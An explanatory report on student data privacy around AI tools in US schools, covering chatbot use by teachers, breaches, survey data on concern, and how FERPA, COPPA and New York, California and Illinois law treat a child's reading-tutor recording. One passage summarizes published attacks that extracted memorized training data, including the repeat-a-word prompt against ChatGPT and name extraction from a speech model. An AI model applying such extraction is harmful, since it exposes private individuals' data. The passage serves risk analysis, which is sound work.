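### Teachers pasting student details into chatbots

When a teacher pastes a student's essay into a personal chatbot account, the school usually has no contract with the company that receives it. Teachers may not think of this as sharing records. A request such as "make this reading plan easier for Jayden, who has ADHD and just moved in with his grandmother" gives the company the student's name, diagnosis and family situation.

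There is little good data on how often teachers do this. Surveys cover whether teachers use AI for grading or special education, but not whether they remove students' names first. Special education teachers who use AI to help with students' formal plans are handling some of the most sensitive information in a school, though some will be using approved tools or leaving out identifying details.

An independent researcher was able to open 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of a general AI chat app because its makers had set up their database badly. The messages included questions about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations*. If a teacher had used the app to write about a student, the researcher could have read that message too.

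Deleting a chat may not remove it. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI said that the order did not cover ChatGPT Edu. Chats that a teacher deleted from a personal account could therefore have been kept under the order, while those deleted from a school's ChatGPT Edu account would have been exempt.

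### Wrong scores and lasting profiles

AI tools almost certainly misjudge some children, because speech recognition performs badly with the youngest speakers. In the Center for Democracy and Technology survey, 23% of teachers also reported that an AI system in their school had not worked as described, had treated students unfairly or had damaged the community's trust. Among the heaviest users, 38% did. These answers cover every sort of AI and depend on the teacher's judgment, so they are weak evidence about reading scores in particular.

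A wrong score does the most harm when it reaches people who cannot check it. A second-grade teacher who hears a child read every day will probably notice that the program has trouble with his accent. A year later, a new teacher may see only a low score in a spreadsheet and put him in the wrong reading group. By then the district may have deleted the recording that could have shown the mistake. Deleting the scores at the same time as the recordings would avoid this, but schools want the scores so they can follow progress over several years.

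For about a decade, Wisconsin used a computer model to warn schools which students were unlikely to graduate on time. Todd Feathers of The Markup reported in *False Alarm* (2023) that nearly three quarters of these warnings were wrong, and that false alarms were far more common for Black students than for white ones. The model used school records such as test scores and did not involve an AI tutor.

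Some people worry that AI tutors will build detailed profiles of students. CoSN's *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student*, from an association of school technology leaders, describes systems that build a psychological portrait from each hesitation and abandoned problem, and warns that the vendor could keep it long after the student graduates. Tutoring programs do collect this kind of data. No well-known case shows that a vendor's profile kept a student out of a college or a job, but such cases would be hard to find because rejected applicants would rarely learn what had counted against them.

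### Identifying students in anonymous data

Researchers have repeatedly recognized speakers whose voices a program had disguised. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams received speech altered by several anonymization systems. Each team built a program to decide whether two clips came from the same person. The organizers scored the programs by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a program accepts false matches as often as it rejects true ones. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect program scores 0%.

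The best teams cut the error rate by 25% to 44% compared with the organizers' attack program. If that program had been wrong 40% of the time, for example, the best entries would have been wrong about 22% to 30% of the time. That would be far better than guessing but still not reliable enough to identify somebody from one clip.

The contest used recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks, much as a child reads a story to a tutor. But most of the readers were adults, whose voices are easier to match over the years than children's. On the other hand, reading tutors seem to keep the original voice, so an attacker would have an easier task than the contest teams did.

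The number of voices a recording is compared with matters at least as much as the age of the speaker. Suppose a program wrongly matches 5% of strangers. Someone who stole the recordings of one class of 25 and had a clip of one child from a family video would expect about one false match, and could probably work out which match was correct. Someone searching the voices of 10 million students would get about 500,000 false matches. A stolen recording is therefore most dangerous to a child when the thief knows the school or class, which is often included in file names and account details.

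An attacker can also extract training data from a model without seeing the stored records, because a model can memorize parts of that data and reproduce them when given the right input. Amid, Thakkar and colleagues tested this on a speech recognition model in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models* (2022). They took recordings from its training data, covered a person's name with noise and had the model transcribe the result. It filled the gap with the correct name 11.8% of the time and with some name from the training data 55.2% of the time. With synthetic speech and text from outside the training data, it still produced the correct name 2.5% of the time.

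Chatbots can leak long passages of their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced text copied from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees.

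Neither experiment involved children's data, and the results apply only partly to a reading tutor. A tutor that returns a score and a scripted reply reveals much less to an attacker than a program that returns a full transcript. Models are also more likely to memorize text that occurs many times than a remark one child made once. The risk is greater if a vendor trains a chatbot on students' conversations and then lets the public use it. Removing names before training, including those children say aloud, would help in either case.

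### Disclosure to immigration authorities

Families without legal immigration status may worry that data collected by schools will reach officials who could deport them. Laird and colleagues devote a section of their report to immigrant students' privacy. The concern has a basis outside education. In June 2025, the Associated Press reported that federal health officials had given immigration officials personal data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. None of the school breaches or enforcement cases above involved a vendor giving records to immigration authorities.

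An agency looking for a family's address would have more reason to ask the school district than to seek records from an AI reading tutor. The roster details that the tutor Amira receives, for example, do not include home addresses. The district's student information system normally holds far more, including home addresses and contacts.

It is hard to predict what students will say to AI tools. A child may tell a chatbot that her father is afraid to drive to work, or read aloud an answer about the country her family left. If the vendor keeps those words, someone with a valid legal demand might be able to get them from the vendor or the school. A leak could also expose them, or the addresses in a district database, to anyone.

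## What teachers, technology staff and parents say they worry about

Parents worry about student data much more than teachers do, and the people who run school technology rank it near the top of their concerns about AI. News reports sometimes confuse these groups, and many surveys count principals, counselors and technology directors as "educators" along with teachers. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. For example, a teacher may trust her school with its records but dislike a software company having them.

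### Classroom teachers

The best national figures for teachers come from the CDT survey behind *Hand in Hand*. The survey covered 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,018 parents and 1,030 students from June to August 2025, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive.

Laird and colleagues found that only 35% of the teachers they surveyed were concerned about the privacy and security of student data that their school may collect and store, but 54% worried about companies having access to the data that AI classroom tools collect on students. The same teachers answered both questions, so the 19-point gap comes from what was asked. The first question was about their own employer, whose staff they know, and the second was about companies that most of them have probably never dealt with. Someone could therefore cite the survey to show that most teachers worry about student data, or that most do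 not.

Teachers who used AI for few or no school purposes were the least likely to be concerned about the data their school holds, at 28%. The survey included no teachers from below sixth grade, so it provides little evidence about the teachers most likely to have a child use a reading tutor with a microphone.

A state survey does include teachers of younger children. *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?*, by Rakisheva, Lindgren and Verschueren, reports that more than half of the nearly 900 K-12 teachers who responded in late 2025 worried about data privacy and student surveillance. That is close to the 54% in the national survey, but the Illinois researchers did not weight the responses to match the state's teaching force, and teachers with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Some respondents may also have been thinking of monitoring software when they read "surveillance".

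In American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), educators in one district named privacy and ethical risks as a concern, along with students relying too much on AI. Even so, 94% of them used AI in some capacity.

### Technology staff and principals

Between January 14 and March 1, 2026, 607 technology leaders in US school systems answered an emailed questionnaire for CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). They rated 13 possible problems with AI in their districts as very, moderately or not at all concerning. Student data privacy was very concerning to 62% and moderately concerning to 36%.

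Only one item scored higher, with 75% very concerned that AI would make new forms of cyberattack possible. This is mainly a worry about criminals using AI against a district, for example to write more convincing fake emails to staff, so even a district with no AI learning tools could face it. Technology leaders also feel poorly equipped to respond, and 65% say the lack of a dedicated budget hinders better cybersecurity.

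The difference between the teachers' 35% and the technology leaders' 62% doesn't measure a gap in concern, because the two surveys used different questions and scales. The technology leaders also chose to answer a long questionnaire on their specialty. Two partners that helped CoSN with its survey, CDW Education and Lightspeed Systems, sell technology to schools.

Despite their strong concern, most technology leaders do not want formal state requirements. When CoSN asked what state education departments should do about data security and privacy in AI tools, 55% wanted non-binding guidance, 20% wanted a list of approved options and 18% wanted formal requirements. Even so, that 18% was the highest support for requirements in any of the seven areas listed. One respondent objected that states tend to impose requirements without paying for them.

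In a RAND survey for the 2023–24 school year, 70% of principals cited concerns about data privacy as a factor in their use of AI, according to eSchool News (2025). RAND also surveyed teachers, but this figure covers only principals. It is weak evidence of how strongly principals felt about privacy, since similar shares cited a lack of training (72%) or uncertainty about how AI could help them in their jobs (70%).

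### Parents and students

In the CDT survey, 69% of parents were concerned about the privacy and security of data their child's school may hold, compared with 49% of students and a little over a third of teachers. When Laird and colleagues asked parents about companies getting data from AI classroom tools, 67% were concerned, so parents, unlike teachers, did not distinguish much between schools and companies. This is understandable, since parents usually see neither the school's systems nor the vendor's and may have no particular reason to trust one more than the other.

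Parents and teachers also disagreed about opting out. Among parents, 72% thought they should be able to opt their child out of AI tools in class before anyone uses them, while 43% of teachers agreed. Teachers may be less supportive partly because they have to plan a different lesson for each child who opts out.

For the annual PDK poll, a long-running survey of American attitudes to public schools, pollsters interviewed 1,005 adults from June 21 to 30, 2025. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) reports that nearly seven in ten parents opposed letting AI software see students' personal information, including their grades and test results. K-12 Dive gives the figure as 68% of everyone in the poll, not just parents. If the figure describes only parents, the sample was much smaller than 1,005. With 300 parents, for instance, the margin of error would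 be about five points either way, which still leaves a clear majority.

In the same poll, 60% of all respondents supported interactive AI tutoring, down from 65% a year earlier. If the 68% who opposed AI access to student data is also a share of all respondents, at least 28% must have supported AI tutoring while opposing that access. But an adaptive tutor needs a record of what the student got right and wrong. These respondents may have been thinking of a school giving ChatGPT its gradebook, and might not object to a math program storing a student's earlier mistakes. The poll question does not distinguish between the two.

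Other polls of parents point the same way:

- **Massachusetts, late 2025.** More than 70% of over 1,300 parents worried about threats to student data privacy, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2026).
- **National, 2026.** In two polls with 3,055 parents in total, 86% wanted technology companies banned from "harvesting" children's data, according to National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026). The union is an advocacy group, and few people would speak up for harvesting children's data, so the word itself probably raised the figure.

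Parents can worry about student data without wanting AI out of schools. The National Parents Union found parents almost evenly split on whether AI helps (46%) or hurts (41%). In late 2025, Count on Mothers worked with university researchers to survey 2,290 US mothers. Education Week (2026) reported that the mothers were uneasy about how heavily schools rely on education technology but thought their children needed to learn to use AI for their careers.

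### Privacy beside cheating and critical thinking

Teachers usually worry less about privacy than about cheating and students losing the ability to think for themselves. The size of the gap depends on who is surveyed and which concerns the survey lists.

Some polls do not list privacy as a concern. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which polled 545 teachers in April and May 2026, has no multiple-choice question on it, although teachers could raise it when asked for their single biggest concern. CoSN's list for technology leaders included privacy but left out cheating and critical thinking, so its results do not show how privacy compares with those concerns.

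Three companies that sell technology have also paid for surveys. Carnegie Learning, which makes math software, surveyed more than 650 teachers and administrators in 2025, and THE Journal's *Survey* reports the results. IBM commissioned Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), which surveyed 1,019 educators, including 626 classroom teachers, in July 2026. HMH, which publishes textbooks and software, asked educators who use AI about their worries. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) surveyed school staff, including counselors and technology directors, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Of these, 303 were in Wisconsin and 132 elsewhere, and the researcher says the results are not nationally representative.

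| Survey | Who answered | Cheating | Weaker thinking or dependence on AI | Student data privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues | Teachers, grades 6–12 | 66% worry about telling whether work is a student's own | 71% | 54% (companies' access); 35% (data the school holds) |
| Rakisheva and colleagues | Illinois teachers | No figure | 90% | More than half |
| Ipsos | Teachers | 55% see AI as mostly a shortcut for students | 54% | No multiple-choice question |
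| Fortune | Mixed school staff | Most common worry | No figure | "A large number" |
| THE Journal (paid for by a vendor) | Teachers and administrators | 78% | No figure | 76% |
| Morning Consult (paid for by IBM) | Mixed educators | In the top two | In the top two | Not in the top two |
| HMH (vendor) | Educators who use AI | In the top three | In the top three | Not in the top three |
| CoSN (vendors among its partners) | District technology leaders | Not on the list | Not on the list | 62% "very concerned" |

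The Carnegie Learning survey stands out because concern about privacy was within two percentage points of concern about cheating. It surveyed administrators as well as teachers, and it counted people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The share concerned about privacy was 76% in both 2024 and 2025, even as the share optimistic about AI in education rose from 67% to 81%.

Teachers may rank privacy below cheating partly because cheating is more visible to them at work. A teacher can come across a suspicious essay any week and has to decide what to do about it before grades are due. If a vendor keeps a recording too long or trains a model on a student's chats, the teacher will probably never find out. Teachers are therefore likely to name cheating first even if they would take a data leak just as seriously.

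### What lies behind the worry

The percentage of teachers or parents who say they are worried does not show what they are worried about. Some survey questions ask about something close to a particular fear, but for other fears there is little evidence beyond how the tools work.

Many people do not know what data a program collects. Education Week (2026) reported that most parents in one survey wanted companies and schools to do more to protect student privacy, and to tell them what data generative AI collects and how companies use it. Before chatbots arrived, a majority of teachers in a 2018 online survey felt pressured to download some apps without understanding what data the apps would collect, according to *Data Privacy* (Genota, 2018).

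A second-grade teacher cannot inspect the servers behind a reading tutor to check whether the vendor keeps its promises, and Amira Learning's published documents contain conflicting statements. Teachers can ask their district to check, if they know that it does. In a 2025 report by CoSN, 77% of district technology leaders said they had a process for vetting the privacy and security of new products, but only 55% said their teachers knew about it and used it, according to Education Week (2025).

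In the CDT survey, 37% of teachers worried about their school requiring them to use AI in class whether or not they found it helpful. This was the least common of the five worries about classroom AI that Laird and colleagues asked about, while 59% worried about AI giving them wrong or incomplete information. According to Ipsos, 39% of teachers said their school encouraged them to use AI in the classroom and 7% said it discouraged them. Most of the rest had no guidance or were unsure what it was.

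Teachers may also fear losing their students' trust. Ipsos found that 59% agreed that AI was eroding trust between students and teachers. This probably has more to do with cheating than with data, because a student falsely accused of cheating on an essay has reason to stop trusting the teacher. Ipsos did not ask whether students hold back when they know a program is recording them. A child who thinks the teacher will replay every stumble might read more cautiously or refuse to read, but that is a guess.

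There is little survey evidence on whether teachers fear being personally blamed for a leak, but they would have some reason to. Few teachers in the Gallup survey had formal guidance on using AI tools, so most could not point to a written rule if a parent asked why a child's name was in a chatbot. A teacher using a program that the district chose and set up is in a better position.

Teachers also worry about being recorded at work, another concern for which good figures are scarce. A teacher who uses a lesson recorder such as TeachFX may reasonably wonder whether a principal could use its analysis in a performance review. An AI reading tutor can also pick up a teacher's voice if she is helping the child at the next desk. Teachers' unions have begun to negotiate directly with AI companies, though about students' data. In November 2026 Anthropic entered a student privacy agreement with teachers'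 unions (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*).

Almost all of these questions are about written records or data in general. The PDK question, for example, names grades and assessment data, which a practice program produces and a reading tutor also calculates from speech. The polls barely cover voice recordings. Laird and colleagues came closest when they asked parents about schools using AI to collect biometric information, such as fingerprints or face scans, to confirm a student's identity, which concerned 69% of parents. Fewer, 56%, were concerned about schools using student data to predict who might drop out or be ready for college.

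Parents may therefore be more protective of data taken from a child's body than of data about schoolwork. The two questions also describe different purposes, so the comparison is loose. A parent who objects to face scans would probably object to a voiceprint, but might be happy for the teacher to hear a recording of the child reading aloud.

### How many teachers have had privacy training

About seven in ten teachers told Laird and colleagues that their school or district had trained them in its student data privacy policies and procedures. The share has been similar in most recent years, so training has not clearly increased as AI tools have spread.

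In an online survey from 2018, 68% of teachers said that nobody had trained them to use education apps without putting their own or their students' data at risk. That looks much worse than the figure from the CDT survey, but the two figures cannot show how much training has improved. Genota notes that two privacy advocacy groups, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and the Badass Teachers Association, ran the 2018 survey. Teachers who already cared about privacy were probably more likely to respond. The question was also narrower, since it was about using apps safely. A yearly briefing on who may open a student's file would count as training in the CDT survey but not necessarily in the 2018 one.

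Teachers' training in AI may not cover privacy at all. According to Ipsos, 44% of teachers said their school provides professional development or training on AI. CoSN reports that 70% of districts had an initiative to train teaching staff to use generative AI tools, up from 51% in 2025. Both figures can be right, because a district may offer a course that many of its teachers have not heard of. Even so, 52% of technology leaders were very concerned about teachers' lack of training in bringing AI into their lessons.

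The National Parents Union says that 18% of teachers "were trained". Malek Ash and Senseman give the same figure for teachers with formal guidance on AI, but a school can issue guidance without training anyone. Neither figure measures privacy training.

Gaps in training could have serious consequences where immigration is involved. In the CDT survey, 41% of teachers had received training on data privacy procedures for when immigration officials come to the school. Seventeen percent said their school or district had shared student information, such as grades, attendance or discipline records, with immigration enforcement during the 2024–25 school year. Some of these teachers may have been repeating what they had heard, as few would handle such a request themselves. Among parents, 66% were concerned about schools sharing data in this way.

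## What United States law allows with a student's recording

A recording of a child reading aloud can fall under several US laws. One federal law covers school records, another covers data that companies collect from children online, and many states have added their own. According to Student Privacy Compass' *2025 EdTech Guide* (2025), vendors must also meet state and school contracting requirements.

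Rosa, the imaginary second grader, is seven. She reads a story aloud on Amira, and her district has chosen to keep recordings until the end of the school year. The laws differ on whether the recording identifies her, who may agree to its use and who can act if the company breaks the rules.

### FERPA: the recording as a school record

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, applies to schools that take federal education money. With some exceptions, a school needs a parent's signed consent to release identifying information from a student's education record.

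An education record is a record that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. According to the definitions on the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a record can be in any medium, including audio tape and computer files. Rosa's recording is therefore an education record, even though it is stored on a company's servers.

The law is less clear about audio that a vendor deletes within seconds. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), a case about students grading each other's quizzes, the Supreme Court suggested that schools "maintain" records when they keep them, for example in a filing cabinet or a permanent database. A vendor that never saves practice audio could argue that the audio is not an education record, though the score it saves would still be one.

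Rosa's parents can ask to hear a stored recording. The school has up to 45 days to respond and may not destroy the file in the meantime. If a district uses Amira Learning's default setting, which deletes assessment audio within 48 hours of scoring, parents would have to ask almost at once.

Her parents can also ask the school to correct inaccurate information. If it refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement that the school must keep with the record and include whenever it shares the record. This could help if Rosa says "wed" for "red" and the program has therefore listed "r" as a sound she has not learned. But a school might resist, because the Education Department has long treated the right as a way to fix factual mistakes rather than to argue about grades.

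### The school-official exception

Schools usually share records with vendors under the school-official exception, which removes the need for parents' consent. It covers outside companies as well as staff. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) lists four conditions for the vendor:

- It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
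- It fits the description of a school official in the school's yearly notice to parents.
- The school has direct control over how it uses and maintains the records.
- It uses the records only for authorized purposes, and passes them on only with the school's permission and where FERPA allows it.

A reading tutor easily meets the first condition, since a teacher or aide would otherwise listen to Rosa read. Direct control is more doubtful. Districts normally establish it with a signed contract, but FERPA does not require one, and the department accepts that online terms of service may be enough if the school or district has agreed to them. It is much less clear that one teacher clicking "I agree" gives the school direct control.

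Parents may not find out which companies count as school officials. The yearly notice must give the criteria for being a school official, but it need not name vendors. Schools must also log who has received each student's records, but U.S. Department of Education regulations let them leave school officials out of the log. Rosa's parents could read both documents without seeing Amira Learning's name.

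FERPA's regulations let a vendor pass student records on for the school if one of the law's exceptions covers the new recipient and the school keeps the required paperwork. Amira Learning therefore overstates the law when its leaflet for parents says it is "legally barred" from sharing children's data with anyone else. The company's promise never to give recordings to commercial third parties goes further than FERPA does, so parents depend on the company and the district's contract for that added protection.

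### Why parents cannot sue under FERPA

A parent who thinks a school has broken FERPA can complain to the Education Department within 180 days of learning about it. The department investigates, tells the school what to fix and gives it time to comply. If the school still refuses, the department can withhold federal money. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios in 2025 that the department had done this "exactly zero times".

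Parents cannot sue under FERPA because of *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). A university employee had told Washington State's teacher-certification office about an accusation of sexual misconduct against a student. The student sued, and a jury awarded him damages, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation. The Supreme Court threw out that part of the award because Congress had written FERPA as an instruction to the education secretary not to fund schools with a policy or practice of releasing records, and had not given individual students a right they could enforce. Families can still sue under state law, as they are doing over the PowerSchool breach.

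FERPA's main penalty also falls on the school, even when the vendor is at fault. If a vendor improperly passes on identifiable records, the district that supplied them must deny the vendor access to such records for at least five years. Other districts can keep using the vendor. As worded, the ban covers improper sharing, so a vendor that used Rosa's recording to train a model the school had never approved, but didn't share the recording, might escape it.

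The federal government has recently taken more interest in student privacy law. *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) describes its growing use of these laws in disputes with districts over transgender students. AASA's *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement* covers a Justice Department opinion on parents' access to school records and on consent for surveys. Neither development concerns what vendors do with recordings, but stronger enforcement of parents' access could still affect AI tools, because a student's conversation with a school chatbot may be an education record that parents can ask to read.

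### COPPA: the recording as a child's personal information

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies directly to commercial websites and online services that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting data from them. It generally doesn't cover nonprofits, so it may not apply to Khan Academy. The FTC enforces the law through a rule that it amended in April 2025. The changes took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them.

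The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* on the eCFR defines personal information to include an audio file containing a child's voice. It also includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognize someone automatically, such as voiceprints. Rosa's recording is covered even if no one makes a voiceprint from it.

The FTC added voiceprints to its children's privacy rule in 2025. In the notice explaining the changes, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), it rejected industry groups' requests to cover only identifiers that a company uses to recognize people, because it thought this limit might encourage companies to collect sensitive data and keep it for later. But it dropped a plan to cover all "data derived from voice data". Critics had said this could interfere with educational technology and speech-enabled apps, and the FTC agreed that it might include data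 that cannot identify anyone.

The length of Rosa's pause before the word "hen" is therefore not personal information by itself. If the company stores it with her name or account details, it probably is, because the rule also covers information about a child that a company combines with an identifier. The rule may not apply to a company that keeps thousands of such measurements with nothing to link them to a child.

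A company generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it records a child. An exception for audio grew out of the Federal Trade Commission's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017). It applies if the company collects no personal information except the voice file, uses the file only to respond to the child's request, does not disclose it and deletes it immediately afterward. A voice assistant that plays a song at a child's request might qualify, but a reading tutor usually won't, since it identifies the student and uses the audio to update her record.

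The amended rule also lets companies keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They must publish a retention policy that states the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. Until August 2026, Amira Learning's US policy was to keep recordings available while the student was actively using the program. It is debatable whether that counts as a timeframe, since a child may use the program for six years.

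When a child uses a service at home, the company needs a parent's consent to disclose the child's data to third parties, separate from consent to collect it, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral. Amira Learning would therefore need a parent's separate consent before giving Rosa's recording to another company to train an AI model.

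A company can store the audio with Amazon Web Services without separate consent if Amazon uses it only to support the service. The company also does not need separate consent for disclosure when it trains its own model on recordings it already holds, because it is not disclosing them to a third party. It still needs consent to use them for training, and for a school tool that consent normally comes from the school.

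The FTC can seek penalties from companies that break the rule, and state attorneys general can also sue. COPPA, like FERPA, does not let parents sue.

### Whether a school can consent for parents

COPPA does not mention schools, according to K-12 Dive. But for more than two decades, FTC guidance has allowed schools to consent in place of parents when a company uses the data only for educational purposes. The guidance is not part of the rule, yet it is the basis on which most young children use online tools in class.

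In January 2024 the FTC proposed writing the practice into the rule. Its draft would have let a school authorize a company to use the data to improve the service the school had chosen, but not for advertising. This would have given vendors a fairly clear answer about whether they could train a reading tutor on its own users' data. The FTC left the proposal out of the final rule because the Education Department was planning changes to FERPA and the two sets of rules might conflict. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA under its existing guidance. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) also notes this gap in the final rule.

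It is unclear whether using recordings to improve an AI tutor counts as an educational purpose. A company can argue that it does because the tutor will understand seven-year-olds better, while a parent can object that the company will sell the improved model to other schools. A court might also give the guidance less weight than a rule. The FTC advises, but does not require, that the school or district rather than the individual teacher decide whether a service's data practices are acceptable. A school probably cannot give the separate consent for sending recordings to an outside AI developer, because its authority is limited to educational purposes.

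### The Edmodo case

The FTC's best-known case on school consent involved Edmodo, an online classroom where teachers posted assignments and exchanged messages with students. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Edmodo of collecting data from children under 13 without valid consent and using the data for advertising. About 600,000 US students under 13 used Edmodo in 2020.

Edmodo relied on schools and teachers to get parents' permission. Its terms of service made them solely responsible for complying with COPPA, but the FTC said the company had not given them the information they needed to comply. Even with that information, schools could not have approved the advertising, because it was not an educational purpose.

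Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay. It had already closed its US service. The order also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had built from children's data collected without proper consent. A vendor that trains a speech model on recordings it had no right to use could face the same requirement, which might cost it more than a fine. Because Edmodo settled, no court ruled on the FTC's view of school consent.

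### New York

New York's Education Law 2-d, passed in 2014, is stricter than FERPA about how vendors use student data. Vendors may not sell identifiable data or use it for marketing or commercial purposes, which the state's regulations define to include developing or improving products for students. On a plain reading, a vendor could not train its reading tutor on Rosa's identifiable recording. Amira Learning's model US contract allows student data to train its speech recognition, so it would seem to conflict with this rule if a New York district signed it unchanged.

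Schools do not need parents' consent to use a tool, but they must publish a parents' bill of rights and information about their contracts. Vendors must encrypt the data. The law also created a state chief privacy officer, a post that All4Ed's *Students' Right to Data Privacy* recommends to other states. The officer can investigate complaints, fine vendors and bar them from student data for up to five years. Parents cannot use the law to sue a school or the state education department.

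### California

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, also from 2014, applies to online services designed and marketed for schools. Companies may not sell student information, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for anything but school purposes. They may use it to maintain, develop and improve their own service, which leaves room for a vendor to train its tutor on recordings. State prosecutors enforce the act through California's general law on unfair business practices. Parents can try to sue under that law too, but only if they have lost money or property, which is difficult to show when the school paid for the tool.

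California tightened its rules in September 2026 with a law that bars technology companies from training AI on student data and restricts their other uses of it, according to Echelman's *Tech companies are selling kids' data* (2026). The law appears to be AB 1159. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *AB 1159* explains that a company could previously market a product to schools, know that students used it in class and still argue that the old law did not apply because it had not designed the product for schools. The bill closes this loophole and extends protection to 2.9 million college students.

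California laws normally take effect on the following January 1. The biggest question for reading tutors is what counts as student data. The existing act covers identifiable information, so a vendor might argue that it can still train on Rosa's recording once it removes her name. That argument depends on whether a child's voice identifies her.

Another of California's September laws lets families opt out of school laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Opting out might keep a child off a reading tutor altogether, which is a less targeted remedy than stopping the vendor from training on her voice.

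### Illinois

Illinois has two very different laws that might apply. Its Student Online Personal Protection Act resembles California's 2014 statute. It bans companies from selling student information or targeting advertisements, but lets them use the information to improve their own products. Since 2021 it has also required schools to have written agreements with vendors and to post a list of those vendors, so an Illinois parent can check the school's website to see whether the school uses Amira. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

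Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, from 2008, covers voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of faces, hands and eyes. A company must get written permission before collecting them. For a seven-year-old, that permission must come from a parent, and the law has no provision for a school to agree instead. People can sue without showing any other harm, and can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. Even so, a vendor that negligently made voiceprints of 100,000 Illinois students could owe $100 million.

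Vendors may have a defense, because the act exempts contractors working for a state agency or "local unit of government", and a company hired by a public school district can claim this exemption. Parents can reply that the Illinois constitution excludes school districts from its definition of units of local government. In 2025, Google agreed to pay $8.75 million to settle claims that it had made voice and face models of Illinois students through their school accounts.

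Illinois also requires schools to get a parent's written permission before collecting biometric information from students. The rule covers voice information only if it comes from a process for identifying people. It would apply to a system that identified students by voice in the lunch line, but probably not to a program that only checks whether a student read a word correctly.

### Why the word "voiceprint" matters

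Amira Learning says it never makes voiceprints. Whether it does makes little difference under COPPA, because Rosa's recording is already personal information, but it can decide a case under the Illinois biometric act. The table shows whether each law applies to what a vendor keeps after recording Rosa through a school tool.

| Law | Recording with her name | Recording without her name | Voiceprint without her name |
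|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| COPPA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York Education Law 2-d | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| California's 2014 student privacy act | Yes | Disputed | Probably |
| Illinois student privacy act | Yes | Disputed | Probably |
| Illinois biometric act | No | No | Yes, unless the vendor is exempt |

The disputes in the third column arise because these laws protect information that identifies a student, and people disagree about whether a voice does. FERPA's regulations treat a "biometric record" as an identifier. The Education Department added a definition of the term in *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (Federal Register, 2008), which covers any record of a person's physical or behavioral traits that "can be used for automated recognition", such as voiceprints and handwriting.

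A parent has a good argument that Rosa's recording meets this definition, because a program can compute a voiceprint from it and use that to recognize her. The definition also lists handwriting, and a handwritten page is raw material in much the same way as a recording. The vendor can answer that the department listed voiceprints, not voices, and could easily have added recordings. The same argument applies in New York, which uses FERPA's definition.

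California's act lists voice recordings separately from biometric information as protected data, so a parent does not have to argue that a recording is a voiceprint. But the list is part of a definition of identifiable information, so a company can still claim that an anonymous recording is not covered.

The Illinois biometric act raises a different problem because nearly all speech software measures voices in some way. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer sued over an AI system that took orders at drive-throughs. McDonald's said that the system did not identify anyone. A federal judge let the case go ahead because the customer had plausibly claimed that the system analyzed features of his voice, such as pitch, that could amount to a voiceprint. The judge did not decide whether McDonald's had broken the law. Still, the ruling gives a reading-tutor company reason to state that it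 makes no voiceprints, and a parent's lawyer reason to examine how the software works.

### Whether schools may hand over recordings for AI training

Several educators told Axios that institutions could technically let companies train AI on student work, though the educators thought this unlikely. The law sometimes allows this with recordings, depending on the child's age, the state, who trains the model and what information is left in the file.

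**The vendor trains its own reading tutor on named recordings.** Under FERPA, a district can probably allow this without asking parents. The department's 2014 guidance allows an email provider to use identifiable student data to improve the service it delivers, for instance by filtering spam. Teaching Amira to understand Rosa's accent is arguably similar. For new products, the guidance mentions only data with all identifying details removed, so the vendor has a weaker case if it puts the improved model into a different product. For children under 13, COPPA's school-consent guidance raises the same question of what counts as educational. New York's rules appear to forbid this training outright, and California's new law should forbid it.

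If the vendor or district gives named recordings to an outside AI company, FERPA generally requires a parent's signed consent. The AI company would not qualify as a school official, because schools do not employ people to build commercial speech models. FERPA has an exception for studies that improve instruction, but the study must be done for the school under a written agreement, and the organization must destroy the identifiable data afterward. A company that wanted to keep the recordings for its next model could not use this exception. COPPA would also require separate consent from the parents of children under 13, and state laws in New York, California and Illinois restrict or ban such transfers.

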